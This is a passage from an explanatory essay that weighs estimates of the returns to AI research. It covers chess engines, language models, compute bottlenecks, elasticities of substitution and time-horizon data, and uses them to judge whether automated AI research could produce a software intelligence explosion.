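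| Record used as the model | Assumption | Time for the third doubling |
|---|---|---|
| World population before the slowdown | p = 2 | 3 months |
| Chip density | r = 5 | 4 months |
| Brains, with proportional returns to selection | r = 1 | 12 months |
| US productivity | r = 0.32 to 0.38 | 10 to 18 years |

Yudkowsky sees the same problem in forecasting from past trends. He objects that there is no obvious way to choose which part of the past to compare advanced AI with, and that people tend to regard their own comparison as the natural one. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to continue at its usual pace even after machines had taken over the research. Hanson compared the arrival of advanced AI with earlier jumps in growth, such as farming and industry, and expected the economy to start doubling every week to month. An online critic compared predictions of advanced AI with past predictions of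 a new world, none of which had come true.

AI software resembles chips in that engineers can measure its efficiency and improve it through many successive percentage gains. The same hardware can also run more copies of a more efficient system. This makes chips a better comparison than an average over the whole economy. But Moore's law is famous because it was exceptional, and someone choosing a technology to follow in 1970 might well have chosen a less successful one. Bloom and colleagues also studied crop yields, which grew by at most a few percent a year despite large increases in research. The comparison with chips is also less convincing for gains in intelligence than for gains in efficiency.

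AI researchers might also work together better than people do. Yudkowsky has the impression that science changed the world no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, although the later period had far more scientists. The problems may have become harder, or discoveries may have to build on one another in sequence, and AI might face the same difficulties. But if the cause was poor communication and bureaucracy, AI copies that share everything they know could have a higher λ. Because r rises in proportion to λ, doubling λ would raise the economy's r to between about 0.6 and 0.8, still below the threshold.

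The human records also count human effort, which automation would make less important. Sunehag (2026) points out in *From Grind to Grasp* that the total computation behind each improvement can rise while the human effort falls. Progress then speeds up if human effort limits the pace. Someone who counted only human researchers during such a transition would see research productivity rise, and could wrongly conclude that ideas were getting easier to find when machines were contributing more.

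## Estimates from the history of AI software

The research record for AI software is much shorter than that for computer chips, but it is more directly relevant to the question. Several researchers have used it to estimate r, the returns to research. Most of their central estimates lie between 0.8 and 2, some below and some above 1, the threshold for acceleration.

### Dividing one growth rate by another

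The simplest method divides the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input over the same years. To see why this gives r, let g_A be the growth rate of efficiency and g_L the growth rate of research input. Jones's equation implies that

d(ln g_A)/dt = λg_L − βg_A

If efficiency grows at a steady percentage rate, the two terms on the right cancel, so λg_L = βg_A and

r = λ/β = g_A/g_L

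Tadepalli provides a recent example. The growth rates are in log units a year, where 0.69 means doubling every year. Tadepalli puts the growth of AI efficiency at 0.92, about 2.5-fold a year, and the growth of staff at leading AI companies at 0.86, about 2.4-fold. This gives r = 0.92/0.86 = 1.07. Each doubling of research input therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the doubling that an automated loop needs to keep up its pace. (Tadepalli's model also has a second condition, which concerns how fast AI takes over the tasks that only people can do.)

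The staff figure comes from headcounts since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. The efficiency figure is a weighted average of four estimates. Half the weight goes to the fall in the computing needed to run a model that reaches a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. This fall is 1.17 log units a year. The other three estimates concern the computing needed for training, and each gets a sixth of the weight: 0.99 for language models, 0.92 for image recognition, and 0.09 for language-model improvements that help equally at any scale.

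Used alone, these four figures would give r values of 1.36, 1.15, 1.07 and 0.10. Dropping the lowest and keeping the relative weights of the others raises the overall r from 1.07 to 1.26. The lowest figure leaves out innovations that help more in larger training runs, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that a handful of these, or better data, may explain much of the measured progress.

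Each figure is also uncertain. The GPQA estimate relies on the prices of a small set of open-weight models between April 2024 and November 2025. Its 90% interval runs from 1.54-fold to 6.75-fold a year, which alone gives values of r from 0.5 to 2.2 with the same staff growth.

### From chess engines to language models

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, treated the simple ratio as a rough estimate and used statistical models where they could. Their best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine whose developers estimate how many Elo points each update adds. Erdil and colleagues converted these gains into the extra computing the older version would have needed to play equally well. Unlike an Elo rating, this measure shows how many more copies of a program could run on the same chips. They measured research input by the number of tests developers ran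 on proposed changes.

The Stockfish data run from 2013 to 2024 and include a large jump in 2020, when the engine adopted neural networks. Erdil and colleagues estimate r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The estimate is only about one standard error below 1, so it is weak evidence against acceleration. They also find that dividing one growth rate by the other would probably overestimate r substantially here.

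For other kinds of software, the researchers had only one data point per field, the average rate of progress over several years. They compared it with the number of authors publishing in the field and used Bayesian inference, which starts from a wide range of plausible values and uses data to narrow it. Epoch AI points out in its summary of the work that nobody can test how well a model fits one data point. It therefore gives more weight to chess than to the other fields, although training a language model has little in common with tuning a chess engine.

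Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill later applied the same approach to language models, using the number of published papers as the input. Their central estimate is 1.89, the highest for any current type of AI system. Eth and Davidson also made a rough estimate for algorithms in general. The median class of algorithms improved by 28% a year on large problems, while US programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year, so r is about 4. They advise particular caution about this figure, since most programmers don't work on improving algorithms.

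The table gives the published estimates. SAT solvers are programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, and linear programming finds the best solution to a problem with linear constraints.

| Source | Domain | Research input | Method | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | Tests of proposed changes | Statistical model of a time series | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
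| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | Publishing authors | Bayesian, one growth rate | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | Publishing authors | Bayesian, one growth rate | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| Erdil and colleagues | SAT solvers | Publishing authors | Bayesian, one growth rate | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming | Publishing authors | Bayesian, one growth rate | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |
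| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | Published papers | Bayesian, one growth rate | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | Published papers | Bayesian, one growth rate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Eth and Davidson | Algorithms in general | US programming jobs and degrees | Ratio of growth rates | about 4 | none given |
| Eth and Davidson | AI software as a whole | Mixed | Judgement based on several domains | none given | 1–4, or 0.5–2 with hardware fixed |
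| Davidson and Houlden | AI software once AI does the research | Number of researchers | Computer vision estimate with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | Staff at AI companies | Ratio of growth rates | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

The ranges for chess and for Tadepalli's estimate are 95% intervals, and the Bayesian ranges are 90% intervals. The ranges from Eth and Davidson and from Davidson and Houlden are judgements.

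The table's eleven rows are also not fully independent. Eth and Davidson base their judgement largely on the results of Erdil and colleagues. Davidson and Houlden start from the computer vision estimate, and Tadepalli's average includes the same rate of progress in computer vision. An error in that rate would affect several rows, so we can't make the estimate more precise by averaging the rows.

### Adjusting for more capable systems

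Most of these estimates measure how much less computing it takes to train a system to a given level. But developers usually use these savings to train a better system, and each copy of a better system does more research. Eth and Davidson therefore think that efficiency alone understates r. They allow up to a factor of two for gains in capability, and up to another factor of two for improvements that multiply the benefits of better training, such as fine-tuning and software that lets a model use tools. This gives their best guess of 1 to 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with a fixed stock of chips, because past researchers had more computing for experiments every year.

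Davidson and Houlden break their adjustments into steps:

| Step | Reason | r after the step |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Multiply by 2 | Cheaper training also pays for more capable models | 2.8 |
| Multiply by 1.45 | Developers improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Multiply by 0.75 | Computing for experiments stops growing | 3 |
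| Multiply by 9/16 | Researchers no longer get new hardware scales with fresh, easy improvements | 1.7 |
| Subtract 0.5 | Returns fall as software approaches its limits before 2030 | 1.2 |

The final value is close to the starting value only because large upward and downward adjustments nearly cancel. Leaving out only the doubling for capability gives 0.6, and leaving out only the factor of 9/16 gives 2.1.

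The evidence for the doubling is thin. Small machine-learning experiments suggest a factor of about 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Davidson and Houlden trust the experiments more but settle on 2. The final r would be 1.0 with a factor of 1.7 and 1.5 with a factor of 2.5, so whether the loop accelerates can depend on which of two loosely relevant kinds of evidence is used.

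The factor of 9/16 has a different weakness. It is the ratio of two estimates of how long training efficiency in computer vision took to double, nine months according to Epoch AI and 16 months according to OpenAI. Davidson and Houlden attribute the difference to OpenAI holding capability fixed, which excludes gains that depend on larger hardware. But Tadepalli describes the nine-month estimate as holding performance fixed too, and gives it a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months, which includes OpenAI's 16 months, so the two estimates may differ only by chance.

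Davidson and Houlden allow r to be three times higher or lower than 1.2 because the estimate is so uncertain. Their range is best read as informed judgement about several poorly measured effects, with a much weaker empirical basis than the chess estimate.

### Who and what counts as research input

Staff numbers at AI companies are easy to find, but they are a poor measure of the research behind AI progress because companies also use ideas from universities and other fields. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, a way of passing information past layers of a neural network. Language models depend on them, but the idea came largely from computer vision. A count of language-model papers or of OpenAI's staff would miss that work.

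If outside research grows more slowly than company staff, the headcount overstates the growth of total input, which makes r too low. Tadepalli reports that research and engineering staff across the sector grow by only about 23% a year. Using that rate instead of 0.86 log units would raise r from 1.07 to 4.4. The true value probably lies in between, since much of the wider sector contributes little to the leading models.

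Erdil and colleagues describe the same problem more generally. When a field is new, a narrow count of its researchers starts from a very small number and can grow far faster than a broad one. They also note that the newest researcher may be less productive than the average. If fast hiring lowered the average quality of AI companies' staff, research input grew more slowly than headcount, and the estimate of r is again too low.

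Leaving out an input that grew quickly has the opposite effect. The most important example is computing for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) recommends weighting the growth of each input by its share of research spending. Tadepalli reports a calculation in which computing makes up about two-thirds of spending and grows 3.7-fold a year, or 1.3 log units, while staff make up the other third and grow by 0.85:

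g_L = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15

With efficiency growing at 0.92, r falls from 1.07 to 0.80. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* puts progress in the main training stage at threefold per year, and with that figure r is about 0.96. Both 0.80 and 0.96 are below the threshold.

An estimate based on spending also has to account for price increases. If a company doubles its research budget but salaries rise by half, it can't hire twice as many people. Treating the whole increase as extra research would overstate the input and make the estimate of r too low.

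Even the weighted calculation may not fully correct for computing. Chan and colleagues point out that some software improvements may have become possible only because computing grew. Estimates of r could therefore include gains that researchers couldn't have made on a fixed stock of chips, and so be too high for forecasting a software intelligence explosion. Ho and Whitfill calculate that, under one common assumption about how labour and computing combine, holding computing fixed would cut r to a third of its value. Even their language-model estimate would then fall to about 0.6.

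Erdil and colleagues tried to use the data to decide which measure of research input is best. They found that often no measure fits the record significantly better than the assumption that research input has no effect at all. Since nobody believes that assumption, the result shows how little information the records contain. It also shows why an estimate of r can depend so heavily on which measure is chosen before anyone looks at the data.

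### Borrowed outputs and unsteady growth

The number of AI researchers a fixed stock of chips can support depends on how much compute a trained system needs to run. But the computer vision estimates measure how much compute developers need to train a system, and the reinforcement learning estimate measures how much experience a system needs to learn. The threshold of 1 doesn't strictly apply to either. According to Chan and colleagues, nobody knows how similar r would be for training and for running AI, so we can't say whether using these measures instead makes r too high or too low.

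Prices measure running costs more directly, but they also reflect cheaper hardware, changes in profit margins and companies' decisions to spend more on training so that a model costs less to run. The uncorrected price of reaching a fixed level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level. Combined with Tadepalli's staff figure, these rates would give an r between 2.6 and 7.9. Uncorrected prices therefore make r much too high, so Tadepalli uses an estimate that removes the effect of hardware.

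Tadepalli also acknowledges that the two growth rates cover different periods. Three of the four efficiency estimates cover roughly a decade from 2012, but the staff figures begin in late 2022. Staff probably grew more slowly in the earlier years, given how quickly companies hired after ChatGPT. If so, dividing the earlier rate of efficiency growth by the recent rate of staff growth underestimates r.

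The ratio method also assumes that efficiency grows at a steady rate. If it doesn't, the equation at the start of this calculation shows the size of the error:

g_A/g_L = r − [d(ln g_A)/dt] / (βg_L)

The measured ratio overstates r when efficiency growth is slowing and understates it when efficiency growth is speeding up. Suppose λ and β are both 1, so r is exactly 1, and staff grow by 0.86 log units a year. If efficiency is growing by 1.06 log units a year and that rate is falling by 20% a year, the measured ratio is 1.23. If efficiency is growing by 0.66 and that rate is rising by 20% a year, the ratio is 0.77. Two researchers who measured the same process at different times could therefore disagree about whether it leads to an explosion, even with perfect data.

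Ho and Whitfill suggest that progress may have sped up when companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. If so, the ratio is too low. They couldn't test this because their data are average rates, which required them to assume a constant rate of progress. They also note that some earlier fits imply a λ above 1, meaning that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace of progress. This is hard to believe, although r might still be roughly right if the errors in λ and β offset each other.

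Finally, economists have mostly checked Jones's equation against economies that grow by a few percent a year. AI software has grown far faster than that. An automated workforce might grow faster still, so even an accurate estimate of r for the past decade might not apply to research done by that workforce.

### False diminishing returns on a bounded test

A test with a maximum score is an especially poor measure of returns to research. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) compares AI spending with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects. The best score rose by 16.1 percentage points in 2021 but by only 3.6 points in 2025, while yearly spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. El Louadi concludes that research effort has diminishing returns and treats this as evidence against an intelligence explosion.

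Test scores can't exceed 100%, so a system that already gets 90% of the questions right can gain at most 10 points, however much it improves. Yearly gains therefore have to shrink as scores approach the maximum, whether or not research is becoming less productive.

A hypothetical system shows how strong this effect is. It starts with an error rate of 51.6% and makes 31% fewer mistakes each year:

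| Year | Error rate | Score | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 51.6% | 48.4% | – |
| 2021 | 35.5% | 64.5% | 16.1 |
| 2022 | 24.4% | 75.6% | 11.1 |
| 2023 | 16.8% | 83.2% | 7.6 |
| 2024 | 11.6% | 88.4% | 5.2 |
| 2025 | 8.0% | 92.0% | 3.6 |

The gains in 2021 and 2025 are the same as El Louadi's, so progress measured in points has slowed by more than three-quarters. Yet the number of questions the system answers per mistake grows by about 45% every year, so by that measure progress hasn't slowed.

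We could also use these numbers to argue for acceleration, but that argument would be as unreliable as the conclusion it contradicts, because questions per mistake on an exam don't measure how much research a system can do, and companies didn't spend $250 billion on improving exam scores. In the example, questions per mistake double 2.7 times between 2020 and 2025, while yearly spending doubles 2.3 times. Dividing 2.7 by 2.3 gives about 1.2, which looks like an r above the threshold.

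AI companies have had to spend more and more to keep progress going, as El Louadi says. He argues that the effort needed for each improvement should fall if an intelligence explosion is possible, but every estimate of r in the table, including those well above 1, is compatible with rising effort.

Efficiency estimates avoid the ceiling on scores by fixing a score and measuring how much computation systems need to reach it. That amount can keep halving long after the score has stopped being informative, but these estimates cover only abilities that some earlier system already had.

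### Both sides of the threshold

Nearly all the ranges in the table include 1. The exceptions are the range for SAT solvers, which are very different from modern AI, and Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models, which starts at 1.07 and doesn't correct for the growth of computing. Davidson and Houlden think r is above 1 with a probability of about 60%, but that figure follows almost entirely from the range they chose.

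Counting only company staff probably makes estimates of r too low, and ignoring growth in computing power probably makes them too high. Either error is large enough to move a central estimate across the threshold, and nobody has measured both well enough to know which is larger.

The estimates are more useful for judging the historical comparisons. The US economy's r of about 0.32 is below every range in the table except the one for linear programming. The r of 5 for computer chips is above every range except the one for SAT solvers. AI software therefore seems to have had better returns than the economy and worse returns than chips, although a large correction for computing could bring its returns closer to the economy's.

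The remaining range of outcomes is wide. Suppose that AI does all the research without duplicating work, and that the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. With the chess estimate of 0.83, a sixteenfold improvement takes five years and a thousandfold improvement takes about 21 years. With the language-model estimate of 1.89, the same improvements take 2.6 and 3.5 years.

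## Whether computing power and human-only tasks limit the gains

Those timings assume that AI does all the research and that research needs nothing except researchers. But AI research also needs computing power for experiments and, for now, people for the tasks AI can't do. If either is scarce, the returns to better thinking can be high while the returns to the whole research process are low.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025), not to be confused with Charles Jones of the research equation, writes that inverting the matrix for one large regression would take him a lifetime by hand but takes his computer a minute. Economics hasn't sped up by anything like that factor, because the rest of the research still takes as long as it did.

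### How easily one input replaces another

Economists measure this kind of dependence with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose that research output F depends on computing for experiments, K, and research labour, L, and that computing has a weight of γ:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, so plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, so the scarcer one becomes a bottleneck. At σ = 0, they work only in fixed proportions, like taxis and drivers. At σ = 1, the formula becomes F = K^γ L^(1−γ).

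The table gives both inputs equal weight and keeps computing fixed at 1.

| Research labour | Output at σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 2 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

At σ = 0.5, unlimited researchers at most double output. At σ = 2, a hundredfold rise in researchers multiplies output by about 30. But doubling the workforce raises output by 33% to 46% in all three right-hand columns. We can therefore learn little from small changes in staffing about the effect of a hundredfold change, which we would need to know to forecast a software intelligence explosion.

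The ceiling on output can be high even when σ is below 1. With equal weights, output can rise 16-fold at σ = 0.8 and 512-fold at σ = 0.9. At σ = 0.5, it can still rise tenfold if computing has a weight of 10%.

### Four AI labs and two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this formula into the research equation in place of the workforce. They assume that AI can fully replace human researchers and that the stock of chips is fixed. Whether growth explodes then depends on σ as well as on duplication (λ) and on how fast ideas get harder to find (β):

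| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 | λ > β |
| σ exactly 1 | (1 − γ)λ > β |
| σ below 1 | β < 0 |

When σ is above 1, the threshold is still r above 1. When σ is exactly 1 and computing has a weight of two-thirds, r has to be above 3. When σ is below 1, research output has a ceiling, so growth can explode only if ideas get easier to find. If they did, a constant number of human researchers could also produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

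To estimate σ, they looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their research between staff and computing from 2014 to 2024. Each of the 27 observations covers one lab in one year. If a lab chooses the cheapest mix of inputs, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing should raise its research computing per employee by σ%.

The baseline estimate of σ is 2.58, so computing and labour are strong substitutes. Whitfill and Wu then tried a version in which researchers need experiments close in scale to the lab's largest models. It replaces raw computing with the number of such experiments a lab can run, and the estimate of σ becomes −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ near zero would make experiments and labour almost perfect complements.

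The same behaviour can support both answers. Suppose the price of computing halves, and a lab with constant staff and wages responds by using six times as much for research. Measured in raw computing, this implies a σ of about 2.6. But if the lab's largest model now also takes six times as much computing to train, the lab can run exactly as many frontier-scale experiments as before, and each costs three times as much. The lab has kept buying the same number per employee despite the higher price, which implies a σ of zero. Similarly, at the four labs, computing became much cheaper relative to wages, but training runs grew so fast that each frontier-scale experiment became more expensive.

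The baseline has better data. But if it described research correctly, adding the size of training runs to the regression shouldn't change the estimate of σ, and it changes it completely. This is some evidence for the frontier version, though adding a variable doesn't always make an estimate more accurate when both equations leave out something important.

The frontier version also depends heavily on an assumption about research computing. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for it at most labs, so they set it at one-third of training computing for every lab in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier-scale experiments constant. Training computing also appears on both sides of the equation, so part of the equation's close fit (it accounts for 98% of the variation) is arithmetic. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a different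 estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which experiments took 90% of research and development computing and final training runs took 10%. A wrong ratio doesn't matter if the true ratio stayed constant for a decade, but we don't know that it did.

The split between the two versions held in most of Whitfill and Wu's checks, such as using only DeepMind's data or leaving out 2024. One check, which calculated the price of computing differently, lowered the baseline estimate of σ from above 1 to 0.89. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but their condition for an explosion is much stricter when σ is below 1. The practical difference may be smaller than this suggests, because with equal weights a σ of 0.89 still allows research output to rise roughly 300-fold.

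### Whether experiments can get cheaper

A lab can get more out of its computing power by learning from small experiments. If researchers can reliably predict the results of a full-scale run from one a thousandth of the size, the same chips support a thousand times as many useful experiments. A constant advantage of this kind doesn't affect whether growth explodes. But if AI researchers kept getting better at such predictions, computing power would limit progress less and less, even without new chips.

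Better software may also reduce the computing power that experiments need. Suppose that each doubling of efficiency doubles both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments that the chips can run. Both inputs then double, so research output doubles whatever σ is, and the threshold goes back to r above 1. This requires software to reduce the computing power needed for experiments as fast as it reduces the computing power needed to run AI researchers. It also requires labs to use the savings to run more experiments. In the frontier version, labs instead use every gain in efficiency to make the largest models more capable, and the experiments have to keep pace with those models.

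Small experiments are also less useful if some improvements work only at large scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates this with a deliberately extreme formula, in which T is training computing, A is the quality of the algorithms and C is capability:

C = min(A, T) × T

If T stays at 100, raising A from 1 to 100 makes the system a hundred times more capable. Any further rise in A does nothing until the lab gets more computing power. Some evidence suggests that progress in language models has favoured large scales. The paper suggests that developers may have looked for algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected to have ever more computing power. If so, this would be less of an obstacle, because developers with a fixed stock of chips would have a reason to look for algorithms that suit small runs.

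### How much more intelligence helps

Even with unlimited experiments, progress may depend on tasks that AI can't do. Benjamin Jones models research as a large set of tasks, some for machines and some for people, and combines them with a constant elasticity of substitution. He then asks how much faster research would go if the machines were more intelligent, which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called the question of the "marginal returns to intelligence."

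A small improvement in machines speeds up research in proportion to their share of research spending. If machines account for a third of the budget, making them 1% better speeds up progress by about a third of 1%. Further improvements help less, because the human tasks take up a growing share of the cost. With σ = 0.5, machines that became infinitely good at their current tasks would make research only 2.25 times as fast. If AI does half of those tasks, and equipment such as microscopes and centrifuges does the rest, infinitely good AI would make research only 1.44 times as fast.

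Extending the range of tasks machines do helps far more. In the table, machines are assumed to be infinitely productive and also to take over some of the tasks that people do now.

| Share of human tasks taken over | Maximum speed of research, compared with today |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

Machines that can do most of the work could greatly speed up research without being anywhere near infinitely productive. For example, if they currently do half of all research tasks, taking over 80% of the rest and becoming ten times as productive would speed up research nearly tenfold.

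Benjamin Jones (2026), in *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, compares research to walking down a corridor of closed doors. AI can suggest which doors are worth opening. DeepMind's GNoME, for example, proposed about ten times as many stable materials as people already knew. But choosing a door is usually the start of a project, and someone still has to find out whether each material is useful.

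Benjamin Jones takes σ = 0.5 from a study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, in which the median estimate was close to that value and the inputs were complements in every field. That study measured how researchers depend on one another in a team, so it is only indirect evidence about people and machines. Jones also suggests that pure mathematics and software design may be exceptions, because nearly all of their tasks consist of thinking, whereas drug development and particle physics rely on experiments. AI research has something in common with both groups, because much of it is software design but researchers have to test their ideas in training runs.

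### Two conditions that both have to hold

These calculations describe a one-time increase in what AI can do on a given budget. Tadepalli asks whether such gains can keep leading to further gains when the chips and the human staff are fixed. He rejects the usual equation's implication that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

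In his model, AI can do a share α of research tasks and people have to do the rest. There are L human researchers, and the chips run AI workers equivalent to another X. Efficiency improvements raise X, while capability improvements raise α. The tasks are complements, and research output R can't exceed either of two limits:

R ≤ L + X

R ≤ L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

L + X is the whole workforce. The other limit is what people could achieve by concentrating on the tasks AI can't do, if AI labour were free and unlimited.

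With Tadepalli's central value of σ = 0.61, his formula for research output gives the following results, as multiples of what the people could do alone:

| Tasks that AI can do | X = L | X = 10L | X = 100L | Unlimited X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 2 | 11 | 68 | 370 |
| 99% | 2 | 11 | 101 | 134,000 |

If AI labour only equals human labour, raising AI's share of the tasks from 50% to 99% adds nothing, because the same chips have to cover more tasks. If AI can do only half the tasks, a hundredfold gain in efficiency doesn't even triple output. Large gains require both. (Thorstad's example, in which the last tenth of a process limits the whole to a tenfold speed-up, corresponds to σ = 0. At σ = 0.61 the limit is about 370-fold, because other tasks can partly make up for the slow ones.)

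To turn this into a growth model, Tadepalli uses A for a general level of AI technology. Each 1% rise in A raises efficiency by η% and shrinks the human-only share of tasks by μ%. With λ and β as before, a software intelligence explosion requires both

r_E = λη/β > 1

r_C = λμ / ((1 − σ)β) > 1

The efficiency condition is the usual one for r, applied to the cost of running AI. The capability condition requires the limit set by human-only tasks to rise at least as fast as cumulative research. In the long run, the smaller of r_E and r_C determines whether growth accelerates. If r_E is 3 and r_C is 0.8, AI workers become extremely cheap, but the tasks only people can do hold back progress. With the values reversed, AI can do almost everything, but there aren't enough AI workers to sustain the acceleration.

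AI never takes over every task in this model. An explosion is still possible because the human-only share of tasks can shrink fast enough for a fixed staff to keep up.

### From time horizons to an estimate

Tadepalli estimates r_E at 1.07, barely above the threshold. Capability is harder to measure because no public list shows which AI research tasks AI can do, so he uses the time horizons published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. An AI system's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs to complete tasks at which the system succeeds 50% of the time.

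He assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and no longer ones. He uses tasks that METR had timed people doing to estimate that the share of research work in tasks longer than T hours falls in proportion to T^(−1.31). Each doubling of the time horizon then automates about 60% of the work that people still do.

Time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, which is a growth rate of 1.93 log units a year. Some of that came from more computing, so Tadepalli attributes 46% of it to software. With research staff growing by 0.86 log units a year, the capability returns are

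r_C = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

He reports 3.45 from unrounded inputs. Each doubling of cumulative research would therefore raise the human-task limit about 11-fold, when twofold would be enough.

This margin is less secure than it looks. The exponent of 1.31 comes from only 15 tasks longer than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. Fitting the same data from one hour upwards gives an exponent of 0.52, which would lower r_C to about 1.4. Keeping 1.31 but setting σ to zero would lower r_C to about 1.3. Making both changes would lower it to 0.5, well below the threshold. METR's tasks also have automatic scoring and clear instructions, which much research lacks. This difference matters more if AI is also improving more slowly at messy tasks than if it is only worse at them, because r_C depends on the growth rate.

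Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each of six inputs from a range of plausible values:

| Conditions that hold | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both, so growth explodes | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

He says that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. The result depends on the ranges he chose to span the published evidence, and the data are too noisy and too focused on past AI development to support a precise probability. He is more confident that efficiency is the likelier bottleneck, because it had the lower returns in 80% of simulations. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth produced one.

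Benjamin Jones's results seem to contradict Tadepalli's because Jones compares the benefits of different improvements, while Tadepalli compares how fast they are happening. In Jones's model, the range of tasks AI can do matters most. If that range is expanding as quickly as time horizons suggest, efficiency can be the constraint even though a wider range would be extremely valuable.

The model counts the computing that runs AI researchers but not the computing for experiments or for training new systems, so the 49% applies only if neither of those becomes a bottleneck. If Whitfill and Wu's frontier estimate is right, there is a further condition, which a fixed stock of chips would not meet unless experiments also needed less computing. The model could also be too pessimistic, because it treats an AI system with better research judgement than any person as only a more efficient worker. That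 system's choice of research direction might contribute more than any number of ordinary researchers.

### Measuring the whole loop at once

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* tries to avoid most of these assumptions. It multiplies three responses around the loop instead of specifying σ or counting tasks: how strongly research effort raises algorithmic efficiency, how strongly algorithmic efficiency raises AI capability, and how strongly AI capability raises research effort. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates even if staff and computing power don't grow.

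The paper assumes that research effort and algorithmic efficiency both triple every year, so it sets the returns to research at 1. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points. To sustain the pace of progress, a gain of 4.5 points has to double research effort, which is roughly 15% per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 differ by one point.

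A rough estimate of the actual figure is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. The paper concludes that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself.

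The fourfold figure is probably too high, since it is the staff's own estimate. It is also for Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Claude Opus 4.8. Research also depends on computing, so making people more productive raises total research effort by a smaller proportion. This suggests the true figure is lower than 9%, at least as an average over the whole period.

But the gain per point may have risen recently, which an average would not show. If the first eight points had made staff only 20% more productive in total, the last eight would have added about 16% each, just above the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. If returns to research are 1.89, the highest estimate for language models, it falls to about 8%, and the average gain of 9% would be enough. If they are 0.83, the estimate for chess, it rises to about 19%.

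Bottlenecks appear in this framework as responses that weaken over time. If training a model involves two processes that use equal computing, and AI can improve only one, making that process a hundred times as efficient would not quite double overall efficiency. Progress would then stall until AI could improve the other. The paper calls this a growth spurt. AI might also improve rapidly at optimising algorithms, where results are easy to check, but more slowly at the broader range of work that matters to the economy.

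Buying more chips with the revenue from better AI could relieve some of these bottlenecks. That feedback loop does not fit the definition of a software intelligence explosion, and according to the paper it would probably be slower, but it could keep progress accelerating when the software loop alone could not.

Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, who co-wrote the paper, said in a note for METR that the calibration is very loose, that the evidence for any one bottleneck isn't overwhelming, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. To estimate σ, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes that AI companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. A much cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

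## Experiments that isolate the gain from research effort

AI companies' staff, computing and data all grew together, so we can't tell from the historical record which of them caused a gain in efficiency. Researchers have run several experiments, mostly on small models, that change one input and hold the others fixed. The results affect how we should interpret published estimates of r, the returns to research.

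### Better data and better methods

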